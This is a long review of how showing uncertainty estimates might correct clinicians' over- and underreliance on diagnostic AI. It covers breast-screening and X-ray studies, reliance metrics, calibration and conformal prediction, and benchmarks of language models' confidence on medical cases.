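# Showing uncertainty estimates to correct misplaced trust in AI-assisted medical diagnosis

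## Misplaced trust in diagnostic AI and the case for showing uncertainty

Diagnostic AI is software that takes a patient's image or record and suggests a diagnosis or marks suspicious areas in an image. A clinician usually makes the final decision, so the benefit to the patient depends partly on how well the clinician can judge when the software is right. Clinicians sometimes follow it into an error, and sometimes reject advice that would have prevented one. One proposed remedy is to show how uncertain the model is beside each prediction. This uncertainty estimate might be a percentage, a phrase such as "low confidence" or a list of possible diagnoses. A confidence score gives the same information, with a higher score meaning less uncertainty. Showing uncertainty is meant to help clinicians adjust their trust to the model's reliability for each patient.

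Breast screening provides an example of misplaced trust in AI. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) asked ten readers from the British National Health Service's screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, to judge 60 mammograms unaided. Six weeks later, the readers judged the same mammograms with Lunit, a commercial AI system that marked any region it scored at 10 or more on a 100-point scale of suspicion. Fourteen of the mammograms showed cancers that the software missed. On those 14, the readers' median sensitivity, or the share of cancers they caught, fell from 71% unaided to 39% with the AI. Eye-tracking also recorded slightly fewer fixations per second on these images with the AI (0.44) than without it (0.47).

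The readers did not always follow the software. On 14 cancer-free mammograms that it had wrongly flagged, they correctly gave the all-clear more often with the AI than without it (39% against 21%). AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, a news report on the full study, describes one normal mammogram with three false prompts. Six of the ten readers marked something suspicious on it when they worked alone, but only two did so with the prompts in view. This was a pilot study with ten readers, and the researchers deliberately filled the test set with AI errors, so the results show how readers respond to errors, not how often errors occur. A false prompt gives the reader a region to inspect and reject, whereas a missed cancer is left unmarked, and on a display with a cut-off of 10, a region that scores 9 looks the same as one that scores 0.

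### Trust, reliance and four possible outcomes

Lee and See's 2004 review *Trust in automation*, written with autopilots and factory controllers in mind, treats trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour. They point out that an operator may trust a machine but lack the time to engage it. For a diagnostician, the most important part of trust is the belief that the AI's advice is right. Reliance is whether the clinician then follows that advice or overrules it. Misplaced trust is trust higher or lower than the AI's reliability warrants.

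Since the advice may be right or wrong, and the clinician may follow or overrule it, there are four outcomes.

| | Clinician follows the advice | Clinician overrules the advice |
|---|---|---|
| **AI is right** | Appropriate reliance | Underreliance |
| **AI is wrong** | Overreliance | Appropriate reliance |

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, adds that appropriate reliance requires the ability to tell good advice from bad and to act on the difference. The table does not make this condition obvious, because if a doctor accepts everything from a very accurate system, the doctor's decisions will fall mostly in the top left cell without demonstrating that ability.

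The two errors harm patients in different ways. Kostick-Quenet and Gerke (2022), in *AI in the hands of imperfect users*, connect underreliance with errors of omission and overreliance with errors of commission. But overreliance can also lead to omissions, as it did when screening readers who relied too much on the AI missed cancers. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, a 2026 study in which AI replaced the first of two readers, also found underreliance in screening. The human second readers dismissed a small number of cancers that the AI had correctly flagged. The same wariness made them better at overturning the AI's mistakes than a human colleague's.

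### Trust in the system and trust in the case

A clinician can know how accurate a system is overall and still trust it wrongly in a particular case. Suppose an AI reads 80 of every 100 X-rays correctly and the doctor knows this. From that rate alone, every reading is equally likely to be right, so the doctor can't tell which 20 are wrong. If the doctor alone would be right less than 80% of the time and has nothing else to go on, the best policy is to follow the AI every time and accept all 20 errors. If the doctor instead overruled the AI on 20 X-rays chosen at random, to match its known error rate, the AI would have been right on about 16 of them.

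The trust described here lacks what Lee and See call "specificity" (a different sense from the medical one). Trust has high specificity when it reflects what the machine can do in a particular function or at a particular moment, and low specificity when it reflects only the whole system over the long run. A published accuracy figure can correct a clinician's view of the whole system, but for a single case the clinician needs information that changes from case to case. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) make this argument in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, reasoning that people who see the same kind of output every time have no basis for deciding when to follow it and when to override it. Clinicians can get case-specific information from their own reading of the image, as the screening readers evidently did against the false prompts, and an uncertainty estimate would be another source.

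### How studies measure misplaced trust

Most researchers who measure trust ask people to report it. Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, reviewed 140 studies, of which 57 measured trust explicitly. Of those 57, 41 used self-reports such as rating scales, 17 observed behaviour, and only 6 used a measure that tied trust to whether the AI was correct (some studies used more than one method). Strong and colleagues warn against treating a rise in reported trust as evidence of appropriate reliance.

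Behaviour is better evidence, though the simplest behavioural measure, how often the final diagnosis matches the AI's, has an obvious flaw. A doctor who would have reached the same diagnosis alone agrees with the AI without relying on it. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) lists two alternatives that start from the person's own first answer. The switch fraction is the share of cases in which people abandon that answer for the AI's. The weight of advice does the same job on a continuous scale:

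weight of advice = (final judgement − first judgement) / (AI's advice − first judgement)

Suppose a dermatologist first puts the chance of melanoma at 40%, sees an AI estimate of 80%, and settles on 50%. The dermatologist has moved a quarter of the way toward the AI's estimate, which gives the AI's advice a weight of 0.25. This weight measures how much the AI influenced the dermatologist, but it doesn't measure whether that influence was good. If the lesion were benign, a weight of 0.25 would have been too high, because the AI's estimate moved the dermatologist further from the correct diagnosis.

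To identify misplaced trust, a study has to compare people's answers and the AI's advice with the correct answer. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) sorts disagreements between a person and the AI by which of them was right at the start. A person who starts with the right answer and receives wrong advice can keep their answer (correct self-reliance) or switch (overreliance). A person who starts with the wrong answer and receives right advice can switch (correct AI reliance) or keep their answer (incorrect self-reliance). The two resulting rates are how often a person rejects wrong advice after starting with the right answer, and how often they accept right advice after starting with the wrong one.

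Many medical experiments show the AI's output from the outset, so researchers cannot record the doctor's answer before the advice. Instead, they report accuracy separately for cases with correct and incorrect advice. These results need a comparison with doctors who receive no advice, because a case the AI gets wrong may be hard for doctors too, and they might have made the same error without it. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, a randomised study from 2026, physicians who saw a wrong AI suggestion gave a matching wrong diagnosis in 29 of 51 consultations (57%). In the other arm, where the software produced suggestions that nobody saw, physicians still made the matching error in 19 of 47 consultations (40%). The difference was not statistically significant.

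Studies also need to report trust separately for cases where the AI is right and cases where it is wrong, because a change in average trust does not by itself show that misplaced trust has been corrected. Suppose an AI is right in 80 of 100 cases, each with two possible diagnoses, and doctors follow it 90% of the time whether it is right or wrong. Suppose also that two different uncertainty displays each lower the overall rate of following to 80%.

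| | Right advice followed | Right advice overruled | Wrong advice followed | Wrong advice overruled | Correct diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No display | 72 | 8 | 18 | 2 | 74 |
| Display that casts doubt on everything | 64 | 16 | 16 | 4 | 68 |
| Display that casts doubt where the AI errs | 72 | 8 | 8 | 12 | 84 |

Both displays make users follow the AI exactly as often as it is right, and both reduce overreliance, but one leads to six fewer correct diagnoses and the other to ten more. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) formalises this difference by dividing the loss into two parts, one from following the AI too often or too rarely and one from failing to tell which cases to follow it in.

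The same ambiguity arises when reliance goes up. Mishra and colleagues had 240 laypeople judge used-car prices with an AI that combined separate assessments of the photographs and the specifications. The researchers fixed the AI's accuracy at 75% whether the two assessments agreed or conflicted, so agreement did not make the advice more likely to be correct. Seeing the assessments conflict did not change participants' decisions, but seeing them agree led participants to follow the advice more often, whether it was right or wrong. A study that measured only how often people accepted the advice might have reported this increase as a success.

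### Two demonstrations with physicians

*Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021) was an early test of how practising doctors respond to diagnostic advice. The study included 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine, who also read chest X-rays but with less training. Each participant saw eight X-rays with a short clinical history and a suggested diagnosis, which was accurate in six cases and inaccurate in two. Human experts wrote all of the advice, but some participants were told that it came from "CHEST-AI", a deep-learning model on a par with experts, and others that it came from an experienced radiologist. Participants rated the advice on seven-point scales and then accepted the diagnosis, modified it slightly or replaced it.

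Both groups performed much better with accurate advice than with inaccurate advice, radiologists by about 40% and the other physicians by about 38%. Among the radiologists, 28% gave the wrong diagnosis every time the advice was wrong, as did 42% of the other physicians. Another 28% of radiologists and 17% of the other physicians rejected all the wrong advice they received. No one saw more than two inaccurate suggestions. The study also had no group without advice, so some of these doctors would presumably have erred anyway.

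Radiologists rated advice about half a point lower when they thought it came from an AI, but the label made no significant difference to their accuracy. They expressed distrust of the AI, yet relied on it as they would on a colleague. Anyone who had measured only the ratings would have concluded that radiologists were in little danger of overreliance. It is also relevant to the remedy that doctors in both groups felt less confident in their diagnoses when they were wrong, though their doubt was often too weak to change the decision.

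The second demonstration concerns treatment, so it bears on diagnosis only indirectly, but it tests whether doctors learn from an AI's errors when they see the consequences, which the X-ray study could not do. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) reports two experiments with a total of 223 physicians. Each physician saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly classified half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as having low sensitivity. The physician decided whether to give each patient the drug and immediately saw whether the patient recovered. The labels were worthless because both groups responded identically.

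In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. Physicians treated 89% of patients with the "high" label and 56% of those with the "low" label. They then judged the drug's effectiveness on a scale from 0 to 100. Their average ratings were 69.5 for the "high" label and 51 for the "low" label, though the correct answer was 50 for both. In the second experiment, with 118 physicians, the drug had no effect, and 70% of patients recovered with or without it. Physicians still gave it to 78% of patients with the "high" label and 37% of those with the "low" label. They rated its effectiveness at 68 and 47, when the correct answer was zero.

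The labels seem to have influenced both the evidence physicians saw and their judgment of the drug. A physician who withholds the drug from "low" patients sees few of them recover on it, and so has little chance to discover that the label is wrong. In both experiments, physicians who gave the drug to more of these patients also judged it more effective for them, although this correlation cannot establish the mechanism. In the first experiment, neither physicians' ratings of the AI's reliability nor their general attitudes to AI predicted how often they gave the drug.

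Vinas and colleagues concede that the physicians' share of the blame is debatable. The disease was fictitious, so medical knowledge was no help. The instructions did not suggest that the classification might be experimental, and doctors have good reason to defer to established protocols about conditions they do not know. Participants came from an online survey platform and reported their own profession. But deference is a better excuse for their choice of whom to treat than for their final judgements, which the recoveries shown on the screen contradicted.

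Experience may not correct misplaced trust in diagnostic AI, even if clinicians learn the correct diagnosis after every patient. They rarely find out that quickly. In the breast-screening study, it took three years of follow-up to confirm that a mammogram was normal. A warning shown with the AI's prediction would reach clinicians without that wait.

### The argument for showing uncertainty

Based on their results, Gaube and colleagues proposed tools that display a measure of confidence in an understandable way, which might sway a doctor who already has some doubt. The 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms beside suggestions from a simulated AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced. According to RSNA's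 *AI Bias May Impair Accuracy*, the radiologist Thomas Dratsch suggested after the experiment that showing the probability of each output could be one safeguard.

The proposal has an intuitive appeal that makes it easy to overlook how much it assumes. Set out in full, it rests on four premises:

1. The estimate signals more uncertainty where the model is more likely to be wrong.
2. The clinician notices the estimate and understands it.
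3. The clinician gives the advice less weight in those cases, without discarding good advice elsewhere.
4. In those cases the clinician's own judgement, or a further test, does better than the AI.

The argument needs all four premises. Premise 1 is about the model and depends on calibration (whether predictions given 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time) and separation (whether wrong predictions receive lower confidence than right ones). If the model makes a confident error, a wrong prediction given high confidence, showing that confidence won't correct misplaced trust and may increase it. The used-car experiment shows how this can happen, because people treated agreement between two assessments as a reason to follow the advice when it wasn't one. Premises 2 and 3 are about clinicians. A display that only makes them warier of AI in general meets the first half of premise 3 but not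 the second, because they then discard good advice along with bad.

Premise 4, that doubt about the AI helps a patient only if something better is available, is the easiest to forget. For the cancers that the software missed, the screening readers' own judgement was better, since they caught most of them unaided. But on the normal mammograms that the software falsely flagged, the readers were correct only 21% of the time unaided, so relying on their own judgement would have spared few of those women a needless recall.

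A made-up example shows how the premises combine. Suppose that an AI errs in 20 of 100 cases and that doctors otherwise follow it. The uncertainty estimate flags 30 cases, 15 errors and 15 correct answers. Doctors notice the flag in 24 of these cases, and in 18 of those they use their own judgement instead of the AI's answer, overriding nine errors and nine correct answers. If they are right two-thirds of the time, they correct six errors and introduce three, so accuracy rises from 80% to 83%. If they are right only half the time, as the AI is on the flagged cases, then however carefully they read the display, they introduce as many errors as they correct and accuracy stays at 80%.

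## How uncertainty estimates are computed and how their quality is judged

The first premise requires uncertainty estimates to be higher where the model is more likely to be wrong. The correct diagnosis for a new patient is not yet known, so the estimate has to come from indirect evidence. Developers can look at how strongly the model's output favours one diagnosis, whether several models agree, or how often similar outputs were right in the past. They can also ask a language model how sure it is. Each of these methods misses some errors, and which ones it misses depends partly on the source of the uncertainty.

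### Ambiguous evidence and missing knowledge

Aleatoric uncertainty lies in the evidence. If two patients have identical records and only one has the disease, no model can classify both correctly from those records, however much data it trains on. Epistemic uncertainty arises when the training data contained too few similar cases, or none, even if the evidence is clear.

*Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (Wang, Duell and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of ambiguous evidence. A lung-cancer screening model wrongly gave a positive result for a 71-year-old man who smoked and drank but was otherwise healthy. The uncertainty score was high (0.916), and the largest contribution (0.48) came from the entry for smoking, which was simply "yes" and so did not distinguish light smokers from heavy ones. An oncologist who saw this said that a yes-or-no entry was not enough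 and that doctors would need to know how much he smoked.

The same paper also gives an example of missing knowledge. The researchers trained a model to sort microscope images of blood cells into eight types, then gave it images of bone-marrow cells of other types. These images can be sharp, and a haematologist might identify the cells immediately, but the model can only choose among the eight types it has learned.

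The difference affects how a clinician should respond to a warning. If the evidence is ambiguous, a clinician who looks at the same evidence may do no better than the model, so the sensible response is to order another test or ask the patient another question. If the model lacks knowledge, the clinician's judgement may well be better. A single percentage doesn't show which case applies.

Even a more detailed estimate can leave it unclear whether the model lacks knowledge or the evidence is incomplete. Wang and colleagues train a second network to reconstruct the patient's record from the model's internal summary of it. They treat a poor reconstruction as a sign of uncertainty, giving more weight to the features that matter most to the prediction. Both networks are expected to do badly on records unlike their training data, so the score should reflect missing knowledge, but the oncologist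 read it as a sign of incomplete evidence.

### Output probabilities and rescaling

Most diagnostic classifiers are neural networks that end by giving each possible diagnosis a numerical score. A formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 100%, and the highest probability usually serves as the model's confidence. This raw confidence is often too high. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) reported that the calibration of neural networks had worsened even as their accuracy improved. It also found that a very simple correction, temperature scaling, was often the most effective one. Temperature scaling divides every score by the same positive number, T, before applying softmax:

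probability of diagnosis k = exp(zₖ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zₖ is the score for diagnosis k, and the sum runs over all possible diagnoses. When T is 1, this is ordinary softmax. A larger T brings the probabilities closer together. For instance, if a network gives melanoma a score of 4, a mole 2 and a wart 0, its raw confidence in melanoma is 87%. Setting T to 2 lowers that to 67%. Melanoma still ranks first, which is why temperature scaling leaves accuracy unchanged, as *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) notes.

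Developers choose T using held-out cases, which have known diagnoses but were not used in training. They pick the value that makes the correct diagnoses most probable overall. Some variants fit a separate temperature for each diagnosis.

Another way to rescale confidence is to replace it with the model's past accuracy at similar confidence levels. *Would an LLM Match into a Residency?* (2026) tested language models on the Spanish examination for medical residents, in which a wrong answer loses marks and a blank does not. Candidates should answer a four-option question if they have at least a 25% chance of being right. Raw confidence cannot show which questions to leave blank, because the largest of four probabilities that add up to 100% is always at least 25%. The researchers therefore sorted each model's answers from seven other examinations by confidence into ten equal groups and calculated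 each group's accuracy. If a new answer's confidence fell in a group where, say, 20% of answers had been right, the estimate became 20% and the model left the question blank.

### Disagreement among models

A single network can make a confident prediction about a case unlike any in its training data. One way to detect this is with a deep ensemble, in which developers train several networks on the same task from different random starting points, run each new case through all of them, and measure how much their predictions differ. Monte Carlo dropout is a similar method that takes less computation because it uses only one network. It runs each case through the network many times, switching off a random selection of the network's units each time.

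Ideally, the networks give similar predictions where the training data was sufficient to learn from and different ones where it was not. This can help separate the two sources of uncertainty. If five networks each put the chance of melanoma at 50%, their agreement suggests that the evidence is ambiguous. If they put it at 90%, 90%, 50%, 10% and 10%, the average is still 50%, but the spread suggests that they haven't learned to classify this kind of lesion.

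Disagreement can be a poor guide to error. Wang and colleagues compared several uncertainty estimates on records from a Singaporean health study, with one model for lung cancer and another for colorectal cancer. They measured the correlation between each estimate and the size of the model's error, where 1 would be perfect. For the deep ensemble, the correlation was 0.18 on lung cancer and −0.26 on colorectal cancer, so on colorectal cancer its uncertainty tended to be slightly lower where its error was larger. Both figures varied widely between runs, and fewer than 3% of the participants had either cancer, which left the networks few positive cases to learn from. A much simpler estimate, the entropy of the output probabilities, did far better, with correlations of 0.68 and 0.70. Entropy measures how evenly the probabilities are spread across the possible diagnoses.

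Agreement can also be misleading if the models share a mistake. In *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models*, Wind, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested groups of three language models on 200 multiple-choice radiology questions. When the models were given only the question, all three in a group chose the same wrong answer to an average of 5.9% of questions. An estimate based on disagreement would have shown no uncertainty about those answers.

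### Prediction sets

Conformal prediction, a method from the 1990s, produces a list of possible diagnoses instead of a percentage. The list is longer when the model is less certain. The most common version, split conformal prediction, works as follows:

1. Developers decide how often the list may leave out the true diagnosis. This rate is called α, so for a 95% prediction set α is 0.05.
2. They take n held-out cases and give each one a score equal to 1 minus the probability that the model assigned to the true diagnosis. A high score means that the model thought the truth unlikely.
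3. They sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the threshold.
4. For a new patient, they list every diagnosis for which 1 minus its probability is no higher than the threshold.

With 99 held-out cases and α at 0.05, the threshold is the 95th lowest score. If that score is 0.92, the set will contain every diagnosis with a probability of at least 8%. *Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI* (Bellotti and Zhao, 2025) describes a patient who may have disease A, B, C or D, with a model giving B a probability of 75%. If the same model gave D 15%, A 6% and C 4%, the prediction set would be {B, D}, and the doctor could order a test to distinguish them. For a patient with a 97% probability of B, the set would contain only B.

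The method works even if the model's probabilities aren't calibrated, but it requires the new patient to be exchangeable with the held-out ones, which roughly means that they could all have come from the same population in any order. The score for the new patient's true diagnosis is then equally likely to take any of the 100 positions among the 99 earlier scores. It has a 95% chance of being in the lowest 95 positions, in which case the set contains the true diagnosis. A poor model still achieves the 95% rate, but its sets are longer. To guarantee a 100% rate, the set would have to contain every possible diagnosis.

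This guarantee is an average over patients, so it can hide failures on the cases where a clinician needs help. Kaur, Jordan and Alaa (2025), in *Conformal Prediction Sets with Improved Conditional Coverage using Trust Scores*, imagine a disease that is easy to diagnose in 90% of patients and hard in the other 10%. Sets that contained the correct diagnosis for every easy case and no hard one would still meet a 90% guarantee. Ideally the guarantee would hold for each patient, but mathematicians have proved that no method can achieve this in a useful form without further assumptions about the data.

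Kaur and colleagues also tested the sets on several large collections of photographs. Among cases where the model's top prediction was wrong, the sets were less likely to contain the right answer when the model was more confident. Temperature scaling did not remove this pattern. In the example above, if the model gives B 97% and the patient has C, then C can have at most 3%, so it falls below the cut-off. The doctor sees only B, which looks like the clearest advice the system can give.

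Their remedy uses information that the model's confidence doesn't contain. They measure how far each new image is from the nearest training image that has the predicted label, and from the nearest one that has any other label. If the image is closer to the one with another label, the prediction is suspect, and the method can use a looser threshold and return a larger set of labels. On photographs of skin conditions, this made the sets more reliable across skin types, even though the method had no information about skin type.

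### Confidence from language models

Language models that answer in words need other methods, because they can word the same diagnosis in many ways. The method that takes the least computation, often called verbalised confidence, is to ask the model for a confidence rating along with its answer. The model generates this rating as text, just as it generates the answer, and nothing ensures that the rating reflects how likely the answer is to be right. Another method is to ask the model the same question many times, with some randomness in its output, and count how often the answers agree. If 16 out of 20 answers give the same diagnosis, however they are worded, the confidence is 80%.

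In *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA*, Byun, Corbeil and colleagues (2026) compared these methods on questions about radiology images, though many of the questions concerned the organ or the type of scan rather than the diagnosis. When they measured confidence by agreement among 20 answers, all eight open models were overconfident. The models were right 43% to 65% of the time, and their average confidence was 19 to 34 percentage points higher than their accuracy. Larger models were no less overconfident. Stated confidence was generally worse calibrated than confidence based on repeated answers, and asking the model to reason step by step first did little to help.

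Asking a model the same question repeatedly measures how consistent its answers are, but a model can be consistently wrong. Wind and colleagues found that taking the majority answer from repeated runs, usually 20, changed average accuracy by less than one percentage point. The models mostly repeated their initial errors.

### Calibration and separation

An estimate can be good in one respect and useless in another. To measure calibration, researchers sort predictions into groups by confidence, compare the average confidence in each group with the share of predictions that were right, and average the differences. The result is the expected calibration error (ECE):

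ECE = Σᵢ (nᵢ / N) × |accuracyᵢ − confidenceᵢ|

Here nᵢ is the number of predictions in group i and N is the total. An ECE of 0 is perfect, and 0.2 means that confidence is off by 20 percentage points on average. The groups usually have equal widths, such as 0–10% and 10–20%, but this works poorly for very overconfident models because almost all their predictions fall in the top group. Some researchers therefore prefer groups with equal numbers of predictions.

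Separation is how well confidence ranks correct predictions above wrong ones, and it is usually measured by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). *Separating Capability from Confidence* (2026) defines AUROC as the probability that a randomly chosen correct prediction has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. A value of 1 means that every correct prediction ranks above every wrong one, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

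Two imaginary models show how far apart the two properties can be. Each diagnoses 200 patients and is right about 160 of them.

| Model | Confidence shown | Cases | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 80% | 200 | 160 | 40 |
| Varying | 95% | 140 | 133 | 7 |
| Varying | 45% | 60 | 27 | 33 |

Both models are perfectly calibrated, with an ECE of 0. The constant model shows 80% confidence and is right 80% of the time. The varying model is right in 95% of the cases where it shows 95% (133 of 140) and in 45% of those where it shows 45% (27 of 60).

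But the constant model doesn't help a clinician decide which patients to look at again. Every comparison between a right and a wrong prediction is a tie, so its AUROC is 0.5. For the varying model, pairing each of the 160 right predictions with each of the 40 wrong ones gives 6,400 pairs. The right prediction has higher confidence in 133 × 33 = 4,389 of them, and 1,822 are ties. Counting each tie as half gives 5,300 out of 6,400, an AUROC of 0.83. The model has low confidence in 33 of the 40 errors, but also in 27 correct diagnoses.

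Rescaling can improve calibration a great deal without improving separation at all. Byun and colleagues applied Platt scaling, which fits a smooth curve from raw confidence to observed accuracy on held-out cases. On closed-ended questions, such as those with a yes-or-no answer, it cut the ECE of the mid-sized models' stated confidence from 0.243 to 0.038. The AUROC of each model stayed exactly the same, because the curve always rises and so never changes the order of the predictions. If a wrong answer had higher confidence than a right one before the correction, it still did afterwards. (Temperature scaling can reorder a few cases when there are more than two possible diagnoses, but it isn't designed to find errors.)

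A low calibration error is therefore weak evidence for premise 1, because the constant model also displays percentages that are accurate on average.

### Confident errors

The varying model's other seven errors are confident errors. They show 95% on the screen, and so do 133 correct diagnoses. A clinician who understands the number perfectly will trust all 140 equally, and will be right to, based on the number alone. Changing the display can't help, because nothing in the estimate distinguishes the seven from the 133. If the display showed 90% or "fairly sure" for the seven, it would have to show the same for the 133. If it carried a warning at 95% as well as at 45%, the warning would appear for every patient.

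Better calibration would not remove these errors either. A model that is right in 95% of the cases where it shows 95% confidence is wrong in one of every 20, so seven errors in 140 such cases are expected.

The display may harm these seven patients. Without it, a clinician who knew only that the model was right in 80% of cases would have reason to put 80% trust in each prediction. The display raises this to 95%, which is more accurate for the 140 cases as a group but increases trust in the seven wrong predictions. A clinician who would have taken a second look at 80% might not do so at 95%, and would then lose the best chance of catching the error.

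An uncertainty estimate can't expose an error the model is confident about, so the evidence has to come from elsewhere, such as the clinician's own reading of the image, a laboratory result or another signal from the software. Byun and colleagues tried adding a measure of whether the model's answer was based on the image. Methods of this kind alter the image and check how the output changes. If the answer stays the same, the model may be relying on what is usual in such patients rather than on what the image shows. Adding this measure raised AUROC by an average of 5.3 percentage points across the eight models, and by 7.3 on open-ended questions. The gains were uneven, and for one model AUROC fell slightly on closed-ended questions. A combined estimate will still give some wrong answers high confidence, though there should be fewer of them.

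### How well current models signal their errors

Purpose-built classifiers can separate right from wrong predictions fairly well. In Wang and colleagues' data on lung and colorectal cancer, the entropy of the output probabilities detected errors with an AUROC of 0.81 for both cancers, close to that of the imaginary varying model. Their own method reached 0.84 for lung cancer and 0.81 for colorectal cancer. Results are mostly worse for general-purpose models, which clinicians and patients now also use for diagnosis.

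The broadest recent test of those models is Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE), from the CRASH Lab at Ashoka University in India. The first version contained 50 difficult cases and measured only accuracy. Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues (2025) reported in *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* that Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro got 51% right, compared with 83% for expert radiologists, 45% for trainees, and 30% for the best earlier model.

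RadLE 2.0, released in July 2026, also tests whether a model's confidence predicts its errors. According to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*, it tested 16 models and a panel of radiologists on 200 cases. The models rated their confidence from 0 to 4 and could answer "I don't know". A correct high-confidence answer earned full points, a wrong one lost the same number, and "I don't know" scored zero. A high-confidence answer therefore gains points on average only if it is more than 50% likely to be right.

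The radiologists' confidence-weighted score was 988.7 out of a possible 2,000, and the highest-scoring model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scored 758. Gemini 3 Pro was the most accurate model and came close to the radiologists on accuracy alone. Its confidence-weighted score can't have been above 758, so much of its distance from the radiologists must come from how it assigned confidence. It could have lost points by being too hesitant when it was right, but the more common problem among the models was being too confident when wrong. Several leading commercial models made many highly confident misdiagnoses, and the researchers found that several models would have scored much better if they had declined to answer more often. Open-weight models and those trained specifically for medicine attempted almost every case and were often wrong, usually with high confidence. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 was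 best at identifying which cases to hand over to a radiologist.

These scores mix accuracy with confidence, so they don't directly measure any model's separation. But different models led on accuracy and on signaling errors, which shows that the two don't necessarily go together.

In dermatology, the problem was that the models' confidence hardly varied. *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (Dolphin and Knowles, September 2026) tested three inexpensive models, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview, on photographs that patients had taken of their own skin. Three dermatologists had diagnosed each case. The models listed up to three diagnoses and rated their confidence in each from 1 to 5.

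On 318 cases, the models' average confidence in their first diagnosis was between 4.1 and 4.2, with a standard deviation of 0.3 to 0.5. Their confidence barely correlated with how difficult the dermatologists found the case, as judged by the dermatologists' own confidence ratings (0.05 for GPT-4o-mini, 0.08 for Gemini and 0.18 for Claude). A clinic that referred patients to a dermatologist whenever the model's confidence was low would refer very few, and those few would not be the ones dermatologists found hard to diagnose.

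Across all the diagnoses the models listed, those with higher confidence ratings more often matched a diagnosis from the panel, although even at 5 out of 5 the match rate was only 67% for Gemini and 47% for GPT-4o-mini. This comparison pools each model's first choices with its second and third choices, so much of the pattern may come from the models rating their first choice above their alternatives for the same patient, which doesn't help a clinician compare one patient with another.

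The study is an imperfect test of premise 1. Dermatologists often disagreed with each other, so a mismatch with the panel is not always an error. A case that is hard for dermatologists may be easy for a model, and vice versa. The researchers also left out the most expensive models. Still, a rating that stays near 4 for almost every patient can't separate right answers from wrong ones very well, whichever cases turn out to be the errors.

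For text questions, Wind and colleagues used repeated answers to measure the confidence of 34 language models that users can run on their own computers. Two radiologists had labelled the wrong options that could plausibly lead to serious harm if a doctor acted on them. When the models were given only the question, their average confidence was 94.9% in correct answers and 87.8% in these high-risk errors. High-risk errors made up 12.0% of all answers, and those given with at least 80% confidence made up 8.0% of all answers. A display that warned only when confidence was below 80% would therefore have missed about two-thirds of the high-risk errors.

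Giving the models better information made errors rarer but did not make the remaining ones easier to spot. When the researchers supplied a clinician's explanation supporting the right answer, high-risk errors fell to 2.6% of answers, but the models' confidence in those errors was still 85.4%. When software searched a radiology reference site in several steps instead of once, accuracy rose slightly, from 76.0% to 78.1%, but confident, harmful errors also rose, from 5.7% to 8.0%. Across all the models and conditions, higher accuracy went with higher confidence in wrong answers, possibly because the easier errors disappear first, leaving those that the model makes consistently.

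A model's stated confidence can be no better than chance at separating its correct answers from its wrong ones when the questions are hard. *Just how sure are you?* (2026) tested several methods of improving stated confidence in two small models that answer questions about medical images. None raised separation above chance on MedXpertQA, a set of questions that require several steps of clinical reasoning.

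Most of these studies used small, cheap or open models, and RadLE 2.0 is the main evidence on the strongest commercial models. Premise 1 is more plausible for a classifier built and tested for one task than for a general-purpose model asked to rate its own answer. Either way, a hospital would need the specific product's AUROC, measured on patients like its own.

### Distribution shift

That last condition matters because every estimate described here depends on past cases. Developers choose the temperature, the curve for Platt scaling and the threshold for a prediction set using data from past patients. If the patients or equipment at a new hospital differ, the estimate may no longer be accurate. Bellotti and Zhao distinguish selection bias, where the development data came from a different population, from population drift, where the population changes over time. Either one breaks the assumption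 behind conformal prediction, so a 95% prediction set may contain the true diagnosis much less than 95% of the time, without any sign of this on the screen.

A change in how common a disease is can spoil calibration even if the images look the same. For example, a melanoma classifier might be calibrated at a specialist clinic where 20% of the lesions are melanomas (odds of 1 to 4). If it gives a lesion an 80% probability of melanoma (odds of 4 to 1), the evidence from the image has multiplied the odds by 16. If the same classifier is then used in a public app where 2% of lesions are melanomas (odds of 1 to 49), it would still show 80% for an identical photograph, but the correct odds would be 16 to 49, or a probability of about 25%.

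This kind of change seems to matter in practice. Dolphin and Knowles cite a 2024 study in which Rikhye and colleagues compared skin images taken by clinicians with those taken by patients. The AI performed worse on patients' photographs, and Rikhye and colleagues attributed most of the drop to the different mix of skin conditions and less to poorer image quality.

When only the mix of conditions has changed, developers can repair the calibration by refitting it on local cases. They need confirmed diagnoses, which can take years to arrive, as they did in the breast-screening study. The patients or scanners may change again in that time.

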